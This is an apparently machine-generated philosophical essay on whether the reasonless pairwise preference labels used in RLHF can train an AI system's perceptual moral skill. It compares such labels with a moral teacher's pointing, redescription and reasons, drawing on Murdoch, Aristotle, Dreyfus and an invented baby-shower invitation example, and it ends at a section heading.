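# Pairwise preference labels and the reasoned praise and correction of a moral teacher

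## Preference labels, moral teachers and the skill of noticing what matters

Developers train AI assistants partly on comparisons. A human rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A preference label records that choice but not the reason for it. Developers use a large number of these labels to build a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

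Moral teachers also tell a learner that one act was better than another. But a parent or a senior nurse usually explains why it was better or what the learner overlooked, and sometimes says that the learner misread the whole situation. Several philosophers think that much of moral competence lies in noticing what matters, which comes before reasoning about what to do. AI systems get much of their training from comparisons without reasons, so it matters whether such comparisons can shape this skill. The question also bears on an older dispute about how people acquire it.

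In an invented case, a user asks an assistant to write a cheerful baby-shower invitation to a colleague who "has been quiet since she came back from leave in the spring". The assistant produces two replies. Reply A is cheerful, with balloons, cake, a joke about sleepless nights and a request to confirm by Thursday. Reply B is longer and gentler. It gives the date and place, and says the colleague is welcome but need not answer or explain if she would rather skip it. The rater picks B, and the prompt, both replies and a mark beside B go into the dataset.

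A teacher going over both drafts with a trainee would start from the same verdict, then turn to the remark about the leave, which the user did not have to mention. The colleague came back in the spring and has been quiet since. She may have nursed a parent, had an operation or lost a pregnancy. The teacher would stress that nobody in the conversation knows why she was away, because a trainee who took the lesson to be "she had a miscarriage" might write something far worse than reply A. The trainee should learn to write an invitation that does no harm if the saddest explanation is true, and the simplest way is to let the colleague stay away without giving a reason. If the trainee objected that the user asked for a cheerful invitation, a good teacher would partly agree, since B could have been more cheerful and still left her a way out.

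A preference label doesn't record what the rater noticed. A rater who saw everything a moral teacher would see can produce the same label as one who likes long messages or finds exclamation marks tiring.

### How raters' choices become training

The modern form of the method comes from work on simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then showed them pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a program attempting it. The contractors chose the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them, in which case the pair was dropped. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. For each remaining pair, a database stored the two clips and the contractor's choice. The researchers fitted a reward function to these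 choices and trained the program to maximise that reward. About an hour of human judgements, with no explanation of what was wrong with the bad attempts, was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

They wanted a way to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, and for which nobody knows how to write a suitable reward. Much tactful behaviour is like this, which is why their motive matters for the moral case.

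The procedure for language models has three stages, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes as follows.

1. Developers take a model that has already learned from a great deal of text and fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers.
2. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and raters compare them. The developers train the reward model on these comparisons, adjusting it until it tends to score the preferred answer higher (a formula links the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater picks one over the other).
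3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it stood after the fine-tuning.

The last stage doesn't require a rater. The assistant learns from scores given by a reward model, which was trained only on raters' choices. In the invented case, the developers adjust the reward model so that B scores above A for that prompt. When the assistant later drafts a note to a bereaved neighbour, what the reward model learned from that pair, along with many thousands of others, helps determine which draft scores higher.

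Two projects of 2022 brought the method to general-purpose assistants. OpenAI hired about 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions better than its predecessor GPT-3. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), the company trained the labellers for the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and stayed in close contact with them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers converse with a model and choose between two responses at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest response, while those trying to provoke bad behaviour chose the more harmful one. The researchers gave less guidance than OpenAI had, mostly letting the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and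 "harmful" meant. They expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have complicated intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into rules.

One of their results shows how much a preference label depends on the quality the rater has in mind. Reward models trained only on helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Models trained on a mixture of the two handled both. The baby-shower prompt has the same tension, because the user asked for cheer and the considerate answer is less cheerful.

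Raters can sometimes record more than a choice. *Preference Data*, by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, describes how raters using Anthropic's early interface marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and could add notes on the conversation. The scale was still reduced to a binary signal for training the reward model. According to Lambert, in 2026 professional workforces with long, intricate instructions produce the preference data for the most popular models. He says AI systems also supply labels, though outsiders do not know what share.

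Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that the datasets available for study typically contain the prompt, the candidate responses and the rater's choice, often with a time and less reliably with an identifier for the rater. They usually contain nothing about the rater's state, such as workload, breaks or what the rater read beforehand. They also don't show which words in the prompt drew the rater's attention.

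The verdicts are also less stable than a tidy database suggests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the influences on them. For example, people welcome a cautious answer in a safety-critical setting and dislike it in casual talk. Reply B is cautious, so another rater on another day could well have picked A. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that many responses express no settled preference because people make up an opinion on the spot when asked. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

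That is a serious but separate problem for RLHF. Moral teachers are also inconsistent, and they may give bad reasons. The harder puzzle remains even when every verdict is sound, because a perfectly reliable rater who always picks the more considerate reply still conveys only which reply they picked.

### Noticing before deciding

Perceptual moral skill is the learned ability to notice the morally important features of a situation before deliberate reasoning starts. The philosopher Laurence Blum gives the standard illustration. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train. The car is not packed, but all the seats are taken and a few people are standing, including a woman in her thirties with two fairly full shopping bags. John is aware of her in the sense that he would not be surprised to learn she was there, while Joan is aware that she is uncomfortable.

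John may hold the same principles as Joan. He may firmly believe that one should give up a seat to a person who needs it, and he may reason well about hard cases. But on the train he doesn't apply his principle, because he doesn't notice that anyone needs a seat. Blum's *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), which takes up a theme from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, argues that good principles and skilful deliberation may be of no use to someone who fails to perceive moral situations as moral situations. The two passengers differ in how salient the person's need is to them, meaning how much it stands out and draws their attention.

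In *Attentional Moral Perception*, Vance and Werner (2022) find three marks of the skill in the work of philosophers who hold such views: saliency, framing and accuracy. Saliency means that the skilled person notices things that others miss, as Joan does. Framing is the ability to recognise that a situation has a moral side without consulting a theory. Accuracy means that the skilled person makes fewer mistakes about the features in question and is better at reading subtle cues for and against, say, the presence of suffering.

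All three apply to the invitation. A writer with the skill sees that the request involves more than party stationery (framing), and she notices the words about the leave more than the cake and the date (saliency). She also does not mistake a possibility for a fact (accuracy), as the over-eager trainee with the condolence note does. A learner could have some of these without the others. For example, an assistant that detected grief in every prompt would score well on saliency, but it would often be wrong and users would find it very annoying.

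Vance and Werner favor a view called attentional moral perception. They claim that our mechanisms of attention tend to be sensitive to morally relevant features, the features that help to make an act right or wrong in the situation at hand. They also claim that these patterns of attention influence moral thought, so a change in what people attend to can change what they judge and do. Most of these features are ordinary, such as a wince, or a traffic light's being red when a car has just hit a pedestrian. This view is more modest than what Vance and Werner call contentful moral perception, on which experience itself represents moral properties. On that view, a skilled observer sees that an act is cruel much as she sees that a coat is red. Its defenders have to answer the objections set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception*, among them that wrongness has no characteristic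 look and that moral properties do not seem to cause anything, including experiences.

The evidence for the two claims is uneven. To show that attention is sensitive to morality, Vance and Werner cite experiments that flashed words for 40 to 50 milliseconds, near the limit of what people can consciously see. Participants identified words such as "justice" and "victim" more often than non-moral words of similar length and frequency. Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, replies that other researchers got the same result with words about fashion and words about transport. Related words prime one another in memory, which explains the effect without any special sensitivity to morality. That objection doesn't apply to other findings Vance and Werner cite. In one, people who looked more at the faces in pictures of everyday dilemmas gave better moral justifications for their decisions, but this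 is a correlation, and a third factor could explain it.

The claim that attention influences choice has better support, from an experiment directly relevant to what a teacher does by pointing. Participants chose between a proposed division of money with an anonymous partner and a default of $50 each. When they had only a second and a half, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own payoff or their partner's. Generous people might look at the partner's payoff first, so the experimenters randomly set the order in some trials, and it still affected decisions. But when participants had ten seconds to decide, the first look made no difference. The study also redirected only a single glance, which leaves open whether people would look in the right place unaided next time, as a teacher hopes they will.

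Toribio has a further complaint that is more useful for thinking about training. She accepts that attention is central to recognising moral properties, but asks what drives it. The red light is salient only to someone who already knows what red lights mean. Similarly, "since she came back from leave in the spring" stands out only to a reader who knows why people take leave, that pregnancies can end badly, and how a baby shower might feel afterwards. A teacher who points at the phrase relies on the learner already knowing all of this.

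In *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, Hutton (2023) agrees that attention can explain saliency, framing and accuracy, but denies that it can explain moral knowledge. Attention gives the observer non-moral facts, such as that a person is wincing. Except in trivial cases, no moral conclusion validly follows from purely non-moral facts, so the observer needs some other way to become aware that the act is wrong. Many of the relevant facts also can't be seen. To judge a remark that contains a racist dog whistle, for example, a listener has to know something about social relations and how the language has been shifting.

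Hutton's other objection concerns moral conversion, where an experience overturns a moral belief instead of applying it. As a young man, Tolstoy believed that progress could justify executions. Then he watched one in Paris, saw the head part from the body and heard it thump into the box, and could no longer believe it. He already knew what a guillotine does, and a friend pointing this out in argument would not have changed his mind. Hutton concludes that emotion changed Tolstoy's belief. He thinks good moral agents tend to feel emotions that fit the situation, and their attention follows their feelings. The execution may instead have made a fact Tolstoy already knew fill his attention, which is different from merely knowing it, but it is not obvious why that would make him give up the theory rather than apply it to a scene he now saw more vividly.

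The attentional sense is the right one here, but the skill can't depend on eyesight, because assistants meet most cases as text. Wu offers a suitable version in *Attunement and Reason*. He argues that many claims about moral perception are better read as claims about attention, and he separates sensitivity in attention from sensitivity in perception. He describes the skill as a readiness to attend that rests on knowledge of how a domain is structured, and his model is the doctor who grasps the gist of a case at once. In this sense, a learner has the skill if it picks out the morally relevant features of a case and gives them weight without a cue to look for them. Applying this test doesn't require settling whether the learner experiences cruelty as such, or whether a language model experiences anything.

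Hutton's argument also implies that noticing what matters, though valuable, is not enough for moral knowledge. A learner could notice all the right things and still judge badly or be unable to revise a mistaken outlook. And if Hutton is right that human attention follows emotion, a human pupil brings emotions to the lesson that neither labels nor reasons supply.

### What a correction contains

A teacher's correction usually arrives in one breath, and it is easy to treat it as a single thing that a label either has or lacks. It has at least five separable parts. In the case of the invitation they might run like this:

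- A verdict: reply B is better than reply A.
- Pointing, which directs the learner's attention to a particular feature of the case, in words or by gesture. "Read the part about her leave again."
- A redescription, which gives the learner another way to characterise what is there. The colleague has gone from "quiet" to "someone who may be dreading this". Murdoch's best-known example, which *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience* examines, is of this kind: a mother-in-law comes to see as refreshingly simple the young woman she had thought juvenile.
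- A reason: if she has lost a pregnancy, a cheerful demand for an answer by Thursday forces her either to come or to explain herself. When a rater writes such a reason down and attaches it to a preference label, it is a rationale.
- An invitation to reply. "What would you have written?" The answer may show that the trainee has drawn the wrong lesson, and the teacher can then correct the correction.

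These parts can occur separately. A teacher can point to a line on the page without giving a reason, trusting the trainee to work it out. She can also give an excellent reason to someone who still hasn't seen where it applies. Tolstoy's case suggests that pointing is sometimes useless unless the learner also comes to see the facts differently, while Joan could probably have got John to see what mattered by nodding towards the shopping bags.

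A preference label is verdict-only feedback, but it differs from a bare "wrong" in the margin because the learner also sees the better answer. Reply B, for example, includes the way out. A sharp trainee who compared the two drafts might trace the difference back to the remark about the leave unaided, but a less sharp one might conclude that invitations should be longer.

We can't yet infer that the other four parts are necessary. Smith (2011), in *Perception and the myth of the moral given*, raises the worry that if moral knowledge is a kind of awareness nobody can put into the form of principles, it is hard to see how people share it or pass it on to children. If what guides good noticing is articulable, meaning that people can put it into words another judge can apply, then a label that omits those words loses something valuable. If it is largely tacit, meaning that it guides judgement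 but is hard to put into words, then the teacher's reasons never conveyed most of it either, and examples with verdicts may have done more of the teaching than people assumed.

Can a learner given only sound verdicts on pairs of answers come to pick out the morally relevant features of new cases without a cue to look for them, or does that take pointing, redescription, reasons or the chance to answer back? The test has to use new cases, since a learner who has merely memorised that B beats A has learned nothing about colleagues or grief. A language model has also read a great deal about pregnancy loss and office manners before any rater sees its answers, just as a trainee has lived among people for years, so labels might shape the skill by getting the learner to use knowledge it already had but wasn't applying.

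## The case that moral perception needs a teacher's reasons

The best defenders of the view that verdicts are not enough are philosophers who follow Iris Murdoch or Aristotle. They wrote about in-laws, apprentices and small children, so anyone using their work to argue against verdict-only feedback has to build the case from their views on learning to see other people justly.

### A mother-in-law looks again

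Near the start of *The Idea of Perfection*, published in The Yale Review, Murdoch recommends that philosophers return now and then to simple facts, as Moore does when he answers McTaggart's claim that time is unreal by saying that he has just had his breakfast. Murdoch's own example is a mother-in-law, M, and a daughter-in-law, D. M thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds D good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and always tiresomely juvenile. But M has excellent manners and behaves beautifully to D throughout.

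M could have settled into her grievance, but she tells herself, "I may be snobbish. I am certainly jealous. Let me look again" (quoted in Katsafanas, *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*, 2024). She thinks carefully about D, and her view gradually changes. She had thought D vulgar and noisy, but now she sees refreshing simplicity and gaiety. Murdoch invites us to suppose that D has meanwhile died or moved abroad, so D's behaviour can't have changed and M can't have gained new information about her.

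As Jamieson (2020) explains in *The Case of M and D in Context*, Murdoch aimed the story at two assumptions common among philosophers of her day, that a private thought matters morally only if it shows in conduct and that moral words express attitudes and do not describe anything. On those assumptions, nothing morally interesting happened to M, yet most readers feel that something did.

The story is a problem for anyone who hopes to train perception by verdicts. M treated D as well when she was a snob as she did after she got over her snobbery, so an observer who compared her conduct in the two periods would have no ground for preferring either. Feedback that depended only on how M treated D would have been equally favourable in both.

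But the example is also awkward for anyone who thinks M needed a teacher, because she didn't have one. She corrected herself by criticizing herself as an observer, not by giving herself a reason to think well of D. The criticism made her less confident in her first reading, so she looked at the same evidence again. A preference label contains no criticism of that kind, though neither does much ordinary teaching.

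Murdoch allows that talking to someone who knew D could have helped. Jamieson imagines M's son telling her what he finds charming about D, his wife. M might decide that a common woman has bewitched him, but to learn anything from him, she would have to suspect that he sees something she doesn't. Jamieson compares this with the duck-rabbit, the drawing that people can see as either animal. You can help someone who sees only the rabbit by telling them that its ears are the duck's bill. That remark directs their attention and redescribes what is there, rather than giving them a premise from which "it's a duck" follows. So if Murdoch is an ally of the teacher, the teacher's "reasons" have to include pointing and redescription as well as explanations.

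It is hard to say whether M's new view of D is better. Katsafanas accepts that it is more loving but finds nothing in the story to show that it is more accurate, since impartial observers might have agreed with her old one. Jamieson thinks M does learn something about D, because a view of a person can become more faithful without any new facts. If Katsafanas is right, someone who corrects M is passing on a standard of love or justice as well as directing her attention, and a rater could not tell which description of D to prefer just by looking more closely.

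Katsafanas also imagines a man called Allen, who idly reads misogynist websites until a colleague he had thought unremarkable starts to look oppressive to him. He finds plenty of reasons there. His case is good evidence that words can change how someone sees, but they made him see worse. Anyone who defends teaching with reasons therefore has to require good reasons from a teacher who sees well, just as anyone who defends teaching with verdicts has to require sound verdicts.

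### Standing in front of the same object

Murdoch has a more general account of how one person comes to see what another sees. Gomes (2013), in *Iris Murdoch on Art, Ethics and Attention*, reconstructs it as the way out of a circle. A trained listener hears that a piece of music is elegant because she has the concept of elegance. A novice doesn't have the concept, and seemingly can't learn it by listening, since he can't yet hear the elegance that would teach him. Reviews alone aren't enough either, because someone who has never heard anything elegant has a thin grasp of the word. Murdoch's answer is that he listens with someone who knows, such as a jazz enthusiast who sits beside him while Coltrane's *Ascension* plays and draws his attention to patterns in what he had taken for noise.

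One of Gomes's examples is the Dinka, a cattle-breeding people who discuss the colour patterns of their animals for hours. They distinguish dark brown (*mathiang*) from reddish brown (*malual*), and consider whether an animal's brown patches are large enough to make it *mading* or are only the smaller mottling called *malek*. A visitor could learn to see these differences by standing at the herd with a Dinka friend. Gomes thinks this would also help the visitor understand *dheeng*, a dignity that covers both graceful looks and generous conduct.

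Another reason to doubt that the visitor could manage alone comes from the philosopher John McDowell's observation, which Gomes borrows, that elegant things may have no purely descriptive property in common. People call novels, proofs, ways of walking and cuts of cloth elegant, and these may form a group only for someone who shares the point of view from which elegance is worth having. "Considerate" is probably similar. Reply B in the baby-shower case is considerate because it lets the colleague stay away, but with another colleague it might be considerate to insist that she come. A learner who relied on some surface property of the preferred replies, such as their length or softer verbs, would eventually make mistakes.

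A teacher's words would not necessarily do better. "That was considerate" contains the same word, and a learner who didn't share the teacher's point of view could misapply it just as badly. Gomes also says that joint attention is a central part of how people normally acquire such concepts, but that Murdoch does not present it as necessary. Gomes considers a novice who listens to music without getting any verdicts on it, and another who only reads reviews of music he has never heard. Gomes doesn't consider a visitor whose Dinka friend silently picks the finer of two animals, hour after hour, though that visitor most resembles a reward model.

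### What the apprentice has to understand

The best-known statement of what moral upbringing is for comes from McDowell, whom Fridland (2017) quotes in *Motor Skill and Moral Virtue*. He says that children learn "to see situations in a special light, as constituting reasons for acting", rather than to conform to rules, and can then use this ability in new and complicated circumstances. Joan uses it on the subway when she sees the woman's discomfort as a reason to stand up, without needing a rule about shopping bags.

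This describes what the child ends up with but not how she gets it. Fridland thinks McDowell comes closer to the truth than the other philosophers she discusses, but she thinks his account still needs to explain which features people become sensitive to and how that sensitivity develops. Her own answer, based on studies of athletes, is that it develops through practice, because doing the right thing in the right circumstances improves a person's ability to pick out what matters in them. If anything, this supports the view that moral perception can develop without a teacher's reasons.

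Julia Annas argues in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) that practice has to come with reasons. She compares virtue to a practical skill such as building. A learner starts by copying a role model, but Annas thinks that merely copying a brave person produces "foolish repetition", not bravery. The learner has to work out what made the model's action right. Suppose an apprentice electrician copies her teacher's wiring exactly and then moves on to a house with a different layout. She will put the cables in the wrong places unless she knows why they went where they did in the first house and can adapt. Annas therefore holds that someone learning a skill needs to understand why things are done as they are, and should come to be able to explain it.

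The demand that the learner be able to explain is the easiest part to attack. Many skilled people are very bad at explaining what they do, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus built an account of expertise around that fact. Also, being able to give reasons at the end of training doesn't show that the learner learned by being given them. A nurse who can say why she sat down before giving bad news may have learned to do it from years of watching and found the words afterwards. But Annas's point about copying still holds, because a learner who has no idea what made the original action right will have trouble when the circumstances change.

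Nancy Sherman's *The Fabric of Character* (1989) applies the argument to young children. Sherman thinks that when a child is furious because another child has knocked him over, a parent who wants to train his temper should work on how he interprets what happened. The parent might point out that the push was an accident, or that the laughter that hurt him was delight rather than mockery. His anger depends on his interpretation, so it tends to change when the interpretation does. On this account, much of a child's moral training consists in learning to tell such things apart, with an adult showing him the difference.

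Praise can work in the same way. Suppose a boy called Leo spills juice down his trousers at a birthday party. Another boy, Sam, announces that he is bored and drags Leo out into the garden before the others notice. If Sam's mother later says "well done", Sam has to guess what he did well. She may have liked that he left the table without a fuss, played outside, or told a useful fib. If she says "you saw that he was embarrassed", she tells him what was good about what he did. Sam then has some idea of what to look for in a different situation, such as when a classmate reads aloud badly.

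She could be mistaken, and Sam may really have been bored. Her remark would then credit him with noticing something he hadn't, although it might still prompt him to notice it next time. "Well done" can't mislead him in this way, but only because it conveys so little.

Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, recommends this kind of feedback. Her example is asking a small child, "Did you see how pleased Grandma was when you thanked her?" She argues that effective feedback must point to specific features of what happened, because this strengthens discernment. Yet she also approves of a wink, a nod, or "Really nice manners today!" on the way home, which are all close to bare verdicts. She values these for their effect on motivation. In the research she cites, external rewards tend to weaken children's own motivation to help, while praise does not, apparently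 because children take it as a sign that they are good at something. So bare praise can make a child proud of her manners without teaching her to notice how they affect other people.

### The argument from shared verdicts

The thought behind Sam's case, and behind M's, can be written as an argument.

1. Acting well depends on seeing the case rightly.
2. Different ways of seeing a case can lead to the same choice.
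3. Verdict-only feedback responds only to the choice, so it rewards all of those ways of seeing alike.
4. Therefore verdict-only feedback cannot select the right way of seeing.

The claim about rewards is hard to dispute, since it more or less spells out what verdict-only feedback is.

M saw D unjustly for years and treated her impeccably. If acting well means behaving properly, Murdoch's story counts against the claim it was supposed to support, that acting well depends on seeing rightly. A defender of the claim can reply that good manners only cover familiar situations. Suppose D turns up one night in tears and asks whether she should leave M's son. Etiquette has no rule for that, and M will probably handle it worse if she still thinks D is silly. On this reading, seeing rightly is what allows someone to act well in a new situation, and McDowell thought upbringing had the same purpose.

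That reply is a good one, but it makes the argument rely more on its weakest premise, that different ways of seeing can lead to the same choice. The premise is obviously true of a single case. John might give up his subway seat because he likes standing by the door. But learners are trained on many cases, so the argument needs the much stronger claim that some wrong way of seeing leads to the same choice as the right one in every case on which the learner gets a verdict. John's preference for the door would show the first time the tired passenger was standing somewhere else. The more varied the cases, the fewer wrong ways of seeing will lead to the right choice in all of them.

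The defender faces a dilemma. If M's snobbery would show in what she does on the night D arrives in tears, a verdict on her actions that night could reflect it. If it would never show in anything she does, it makes no difference to how well she acts. Murdoch would answer that what M is like inside still matters. Perhaps it does, but that would be a different argument.

The argument's best defence is that the difference would show up in a case nobody thought to include. Trainers choose their cases beforehand, and the night of tears is the sort of case they leave out. Sam's mother can rule out the garden in one sentence, without staging a spilled drink, a bad reading and a torn shirt. How many wrong ways of seeing remain after a given number of comparisons is a mathematical question. But this version of the argument is about which cases the training covers and how much effort it takes, so it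 no longer shows that verdicts cannot teach moral perception.

M's story may also make the problem look worse for language models than it is. Murdoch designed the example so that M's thoughts about D stay hidden, but an assistant answers in words, which often reveal how the writer sees someone. If M had to write to a cousin about her new daughter-in-law, one draft might describe D as "common" and another as "unaffected". A rater could choose between those drafts, and the choice would bear on the view of D that M's manners had concealed. However, a model could learn to write "unaffected" about everyone, and its wording would then conceal how it sees people, as M's manners did.

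### Aristotle's learner

Aristotle is the main authority for the idea that people become good by practice. He says people become just by acting justly, as they become harpists by playing the harp. He also says that practical wisdom comes mostly from teaching, while virtues of character come from habituation, meaning repeated action from an early age. If habituation includes no reasons, Aristotle believed that much moral learning could happen without them. Scholars disagree about whether he believed this.

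Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, sets out the reading that others mostly argue with. He takes from Aristotle a distinction between "the that" and "the because". Someone who has "the that" knows that particular actions are noble or just in their circumstances. Someone who also has "the because" understands why, and can work out what to do when circumstances vary. Burnyeat's beginner hears from an adult that it is just to share his belongings. He shares them, and over time comes to enjoy sharing for its own sake, at which point the judgement is his own. He still lacks virtue, since only understanding "the because" can finally correct and perfect his perception of "the that".

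People usually count Burnyeat among those who put reason into habituation, yet a surprising amount of his first stage consists of verdicts, from which the learner finds out that this act was just and that one wasn't. According to Burnyeat, Aristotle thought the noble and the just are hard to state neatly as rules. The learner instead forms a general attitude from a scattered range of particular cases, and no set of rules could replace it. This description of how a learner might generalise from verdicts strongly favours a defender of preference labels. But it doesn't show how the learner could get from verdicts to "the because", the explanation of why an act is just. The learner also has to carry out the actions and come to take pleasure in them. In RLHF the model produces answers and training favours the ones that score well, but a score is not obviously anything like enjoying an act because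 it is just.

Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, asks how learners acquire two parts of virtue: the ability to identify virtuous acts and the desire to do them for their own sake. He thinks the understanding of why those acts are virtuous comes from teaching. Vigani reports that he accuses both Burnyeat and Sherman of smuggling instruction into habituation, because he thinks that even pointing out to a learner which actions are virtuous is teaching. In Curzer's own account, learners find out what is right mostly by being stopped from acting wrongly and left to discover the right act themselves, and their fear of punishment gradually gives way to shame. To support separating habituation from teaching, he relies on Aristotle's comparison of a pupil's soul to ground that farmers must finish preparing before they sow.

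By that standard, a preference label is instruction, since it tells the learner which option was better. The scholars therefore disagree partly about whether a learner at this stage should get even verdicts, not just about reasons versus verdicts.

Harley, in *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle*, goes further and argues that habituation is entirely non-rational. It produces someone who wants honour, fears shame, and takes the noble to be whatever people honour. Teaching then supplies the reasons. Critics of training on approval fear that it produces a learner much like this, who knows what earns praise and nothing deeper. Hampson (2022), in *The learner's motivation and the structure of habituation in Aristotle*, is more hopeful about practice. She argues that learners discover something by acting virtuously that they don't discover by watching others, and that this can change their motives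 even if they didn't start with good ones.

This leads to what the philosopher R. S. Peters called the paradox of moral education, which Kristján Kristjánsson later took up. If habituation is mindless drill, it seems unable to produce someone who thinks critically and does the right thing of her own accord, and it may even damage the capacities she would need. The same worry applies to any learner who is trained on verdicts and then expected to show judgement.

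Vigani replies that the paradox rests on a misreading. The part of the soul that Aristotle calls non-rational can still listen to reason and be persuaded by it. Habituation may begin before teaching, as Curzer's farmers prepare the ground before they sow, but Aristotle says it continues into adulthood, so at least some teaching must happen alongside it. He also says that habituation requires teachers, whereas drill would need only someone to enforce the rules. I think these points defeat a strict separation of the two stages, but they don't show that the early lessons are full of explanations.

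Vigani's own case suggests that they aren't. She describes a child learning to say "please" and "thank you". The parents say the words themselves and later correct the child when she leaves them out. After that they ask "What do you say?", and in time they only raise an eyebrow or clear their throat. If the child still doesn't say thank you, a parent may just wait, which Vigani notes turns the child's attention back to the person who handed over the toy. Nobody explains anything, and an eighteen-month-old wouldn't be interested in an explanation. The training still isn't mindless, because the adult points and then gives the child a chance to correct herself. Discussions of respect and gratitude can come later. In the terms of the baby-shower lesson, the child gets verdicts, pointing and an invitation to try again, but hardly any reasons.

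Vigani also describes teaching by questions that lead learners to an answer. A ski instructor with a group at an icy slope asks whether it is better to stand on both feet or on the downhill foot, and has them try both. No one gives a reason, but the instructor has chosen two options that differ in the one respect that matters, which directs the learners' attention to it. Replies A and B differ in length, tone and jokes as well as in whether they let the colleague stay away, and a pair that differed only in that last respect would have taught more.

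The hardest example for the teacher's side comes from the same article. Baseball players at Duke University train by watching pitches in virtual reality and calling each one a ball or a strike. After every correct call, the simulation stops earlier in the pitch, so the players have to rely on earlier and earlier cues. Vigani offers this as a case of training attention, but nothing in the drill as she describes it names the cues, which fits badly with her claim that effective feedback has to spell out the relevant features. The comparison with morals is loose, because a pitch is a ball or a strike by a fixed standard and the drill can repeat it thousands of times, whereas an event like Leo spilling his juice happens once. Still, the players learn where to look by finding out only whether their calls were right.

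## The case that comparisons without reasons can be enough

Some philosophers think most expertise, including moral expertise, develops roughly as the Duke baseball players' did. If these philosophers are right, a teacher's reasons matter less than they seem to, and may even be a poor account of what the teacher sees.

### From rules to responses

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991), in *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*, describe how people learn to drive and to play chess, then ask what would follow if ethics were the same kind of skill. On their account, a learner goes through five stages.

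A novice driver gets rules that need no experience to follow, such as changing gear at a certain speed. A novice chess player learns a point value for each piece and a rule to make any exchange that gains points. These rules soon fail, because a driver who follows them stalls a loaded car on a hill, and a chess player who follows them falls for every sacrifice. The advanced beginner starts to recognise things that nobody has defined, such as the sound of a straining engine. His instructor may point out examples and give him a maxim, "shift down when it strains", but the maxim is no use until he can recognise the sound. The brothers think a few good examples teach the sound better than any number of words.

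At the third stage, competence, the learner recognises more than he can handle, so he picks a plan and attends only to what bears on it. Nobody can give him rules for picking plans, so he tries them out and feels elated or sick depending on how they go. After enough of this he becomes proficient: he notices what is important in a situation without looking for it, though he still has to decide what to do. A proficient driver coming to a bend in the rain senses that he is going too fast and then considers whether to brake, while an expert lifts his foot off the accelerator without deliberating.

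The step that matters for moral perception is the one from competence to proficiency, because it changes what stands out to the learner. In the brothers' account, this change comes from a long run of outcomes rather than from explanation, and the learner finds out little more from each outcome than whether his plan worked.

They support their picture of the expert with a small experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers that came as beeps, about one a second. He more than held his own. The experiment tested only one player and the brothers give no scores, but it suggests that very good chess needs little conscious analysis. It gives no evidence about how Kaplan got so good, and chess masters usually spend years on books in which stronger players explain their moves.

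As an example from ethics, the brothers imagine a child who has learned never to lie. A killer asks where her friend is hiding, she tells him, and the friend dies. She regrets this and adopts the maxim that one may lie when the truth could get someone seriously hurt. That maxim will also fail at some point, and with enough experience she will lie or tell the truth as the situation requires, without consulting a rule.

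A driver who skids knows that something has gone wrong, but it is less obvious what counts as a mistake in ethics. The brothers answer that expert conduct is whatever is done and approved by people already accepted as ethical experts. They admit that this is circular but deny that it is viciously so. Their answer suits preference labels unusually well, since a label is a record of approval. But it requires the people approving to be accepted as ethical experts, and a developer who hires raters online has not usually checked that anyone regards them as wise. A community with bad standards would also presumably train experts in those standards. The brothers accept that people can criticise their community's ethics, but say that such criticism needs a justification from somewhere else.

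They also think the learner must feel suitable satisfaction or regret, because someone who enjoyed skidding would never become an ordinary good driver. One thing regret does for the driver is settle whether an outcome counts for or against what he did. A language model may feel nothing, but in RLHF the training procedure settles this. If regret also keeps a person's mind on what went wrong, a model trained on labels may lack something that the child in the story had.

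### Moral perception as know-how

McDowell accused intuitionists, who hold that people can grasp moral truths directly, of giving moral insight the credibility that eyesight has earned. Virtue ethicists who say that a kind person "sees" what to do are open to the same charge. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argues that their best reply is to model the virtues on practical skills. A sailor can see that a gust is coming because she has spent years on the water, not because she has an extra sense, and anyone who doubts her can wait for the gust. If kindness is know-how of this sort, "seeing" that a colleague is dreading a party needs no special faculty either, although there may be no later event that would confirm it.

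Jacobson thinks the skill model undermines some of virtue ethics' central ambitions, above all its most idealised claims about virtuous people. He recommends a less exalted picture of virtue, based on a more realistic psychology.

De Cruz, in *Skilled Seemings*, reviews research on expertise and finds that superior perception and memory stay within the domain where a person trained. Chess players recall chess positions unusually well but are no better at other memory tasks, and a gem expert would have no advantage in judging orchids. If moral skills are similar, a person could be very perceptive about grief and obtuse about money, and we should not expect to meet the traditional wise man who sees rightly in every domain. Annas's ideal of a virtuous person who can also explain what she does also begins to look demanding.

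This helps the defender of preference labels, because a learner doesn't have to become a sage to count as having some perceptual moral skill. But the narrowness of skills is also a reason to doubt that labels on invitations and condolence notes would improve a model's answers about debt.

### What a stated reason leaves out

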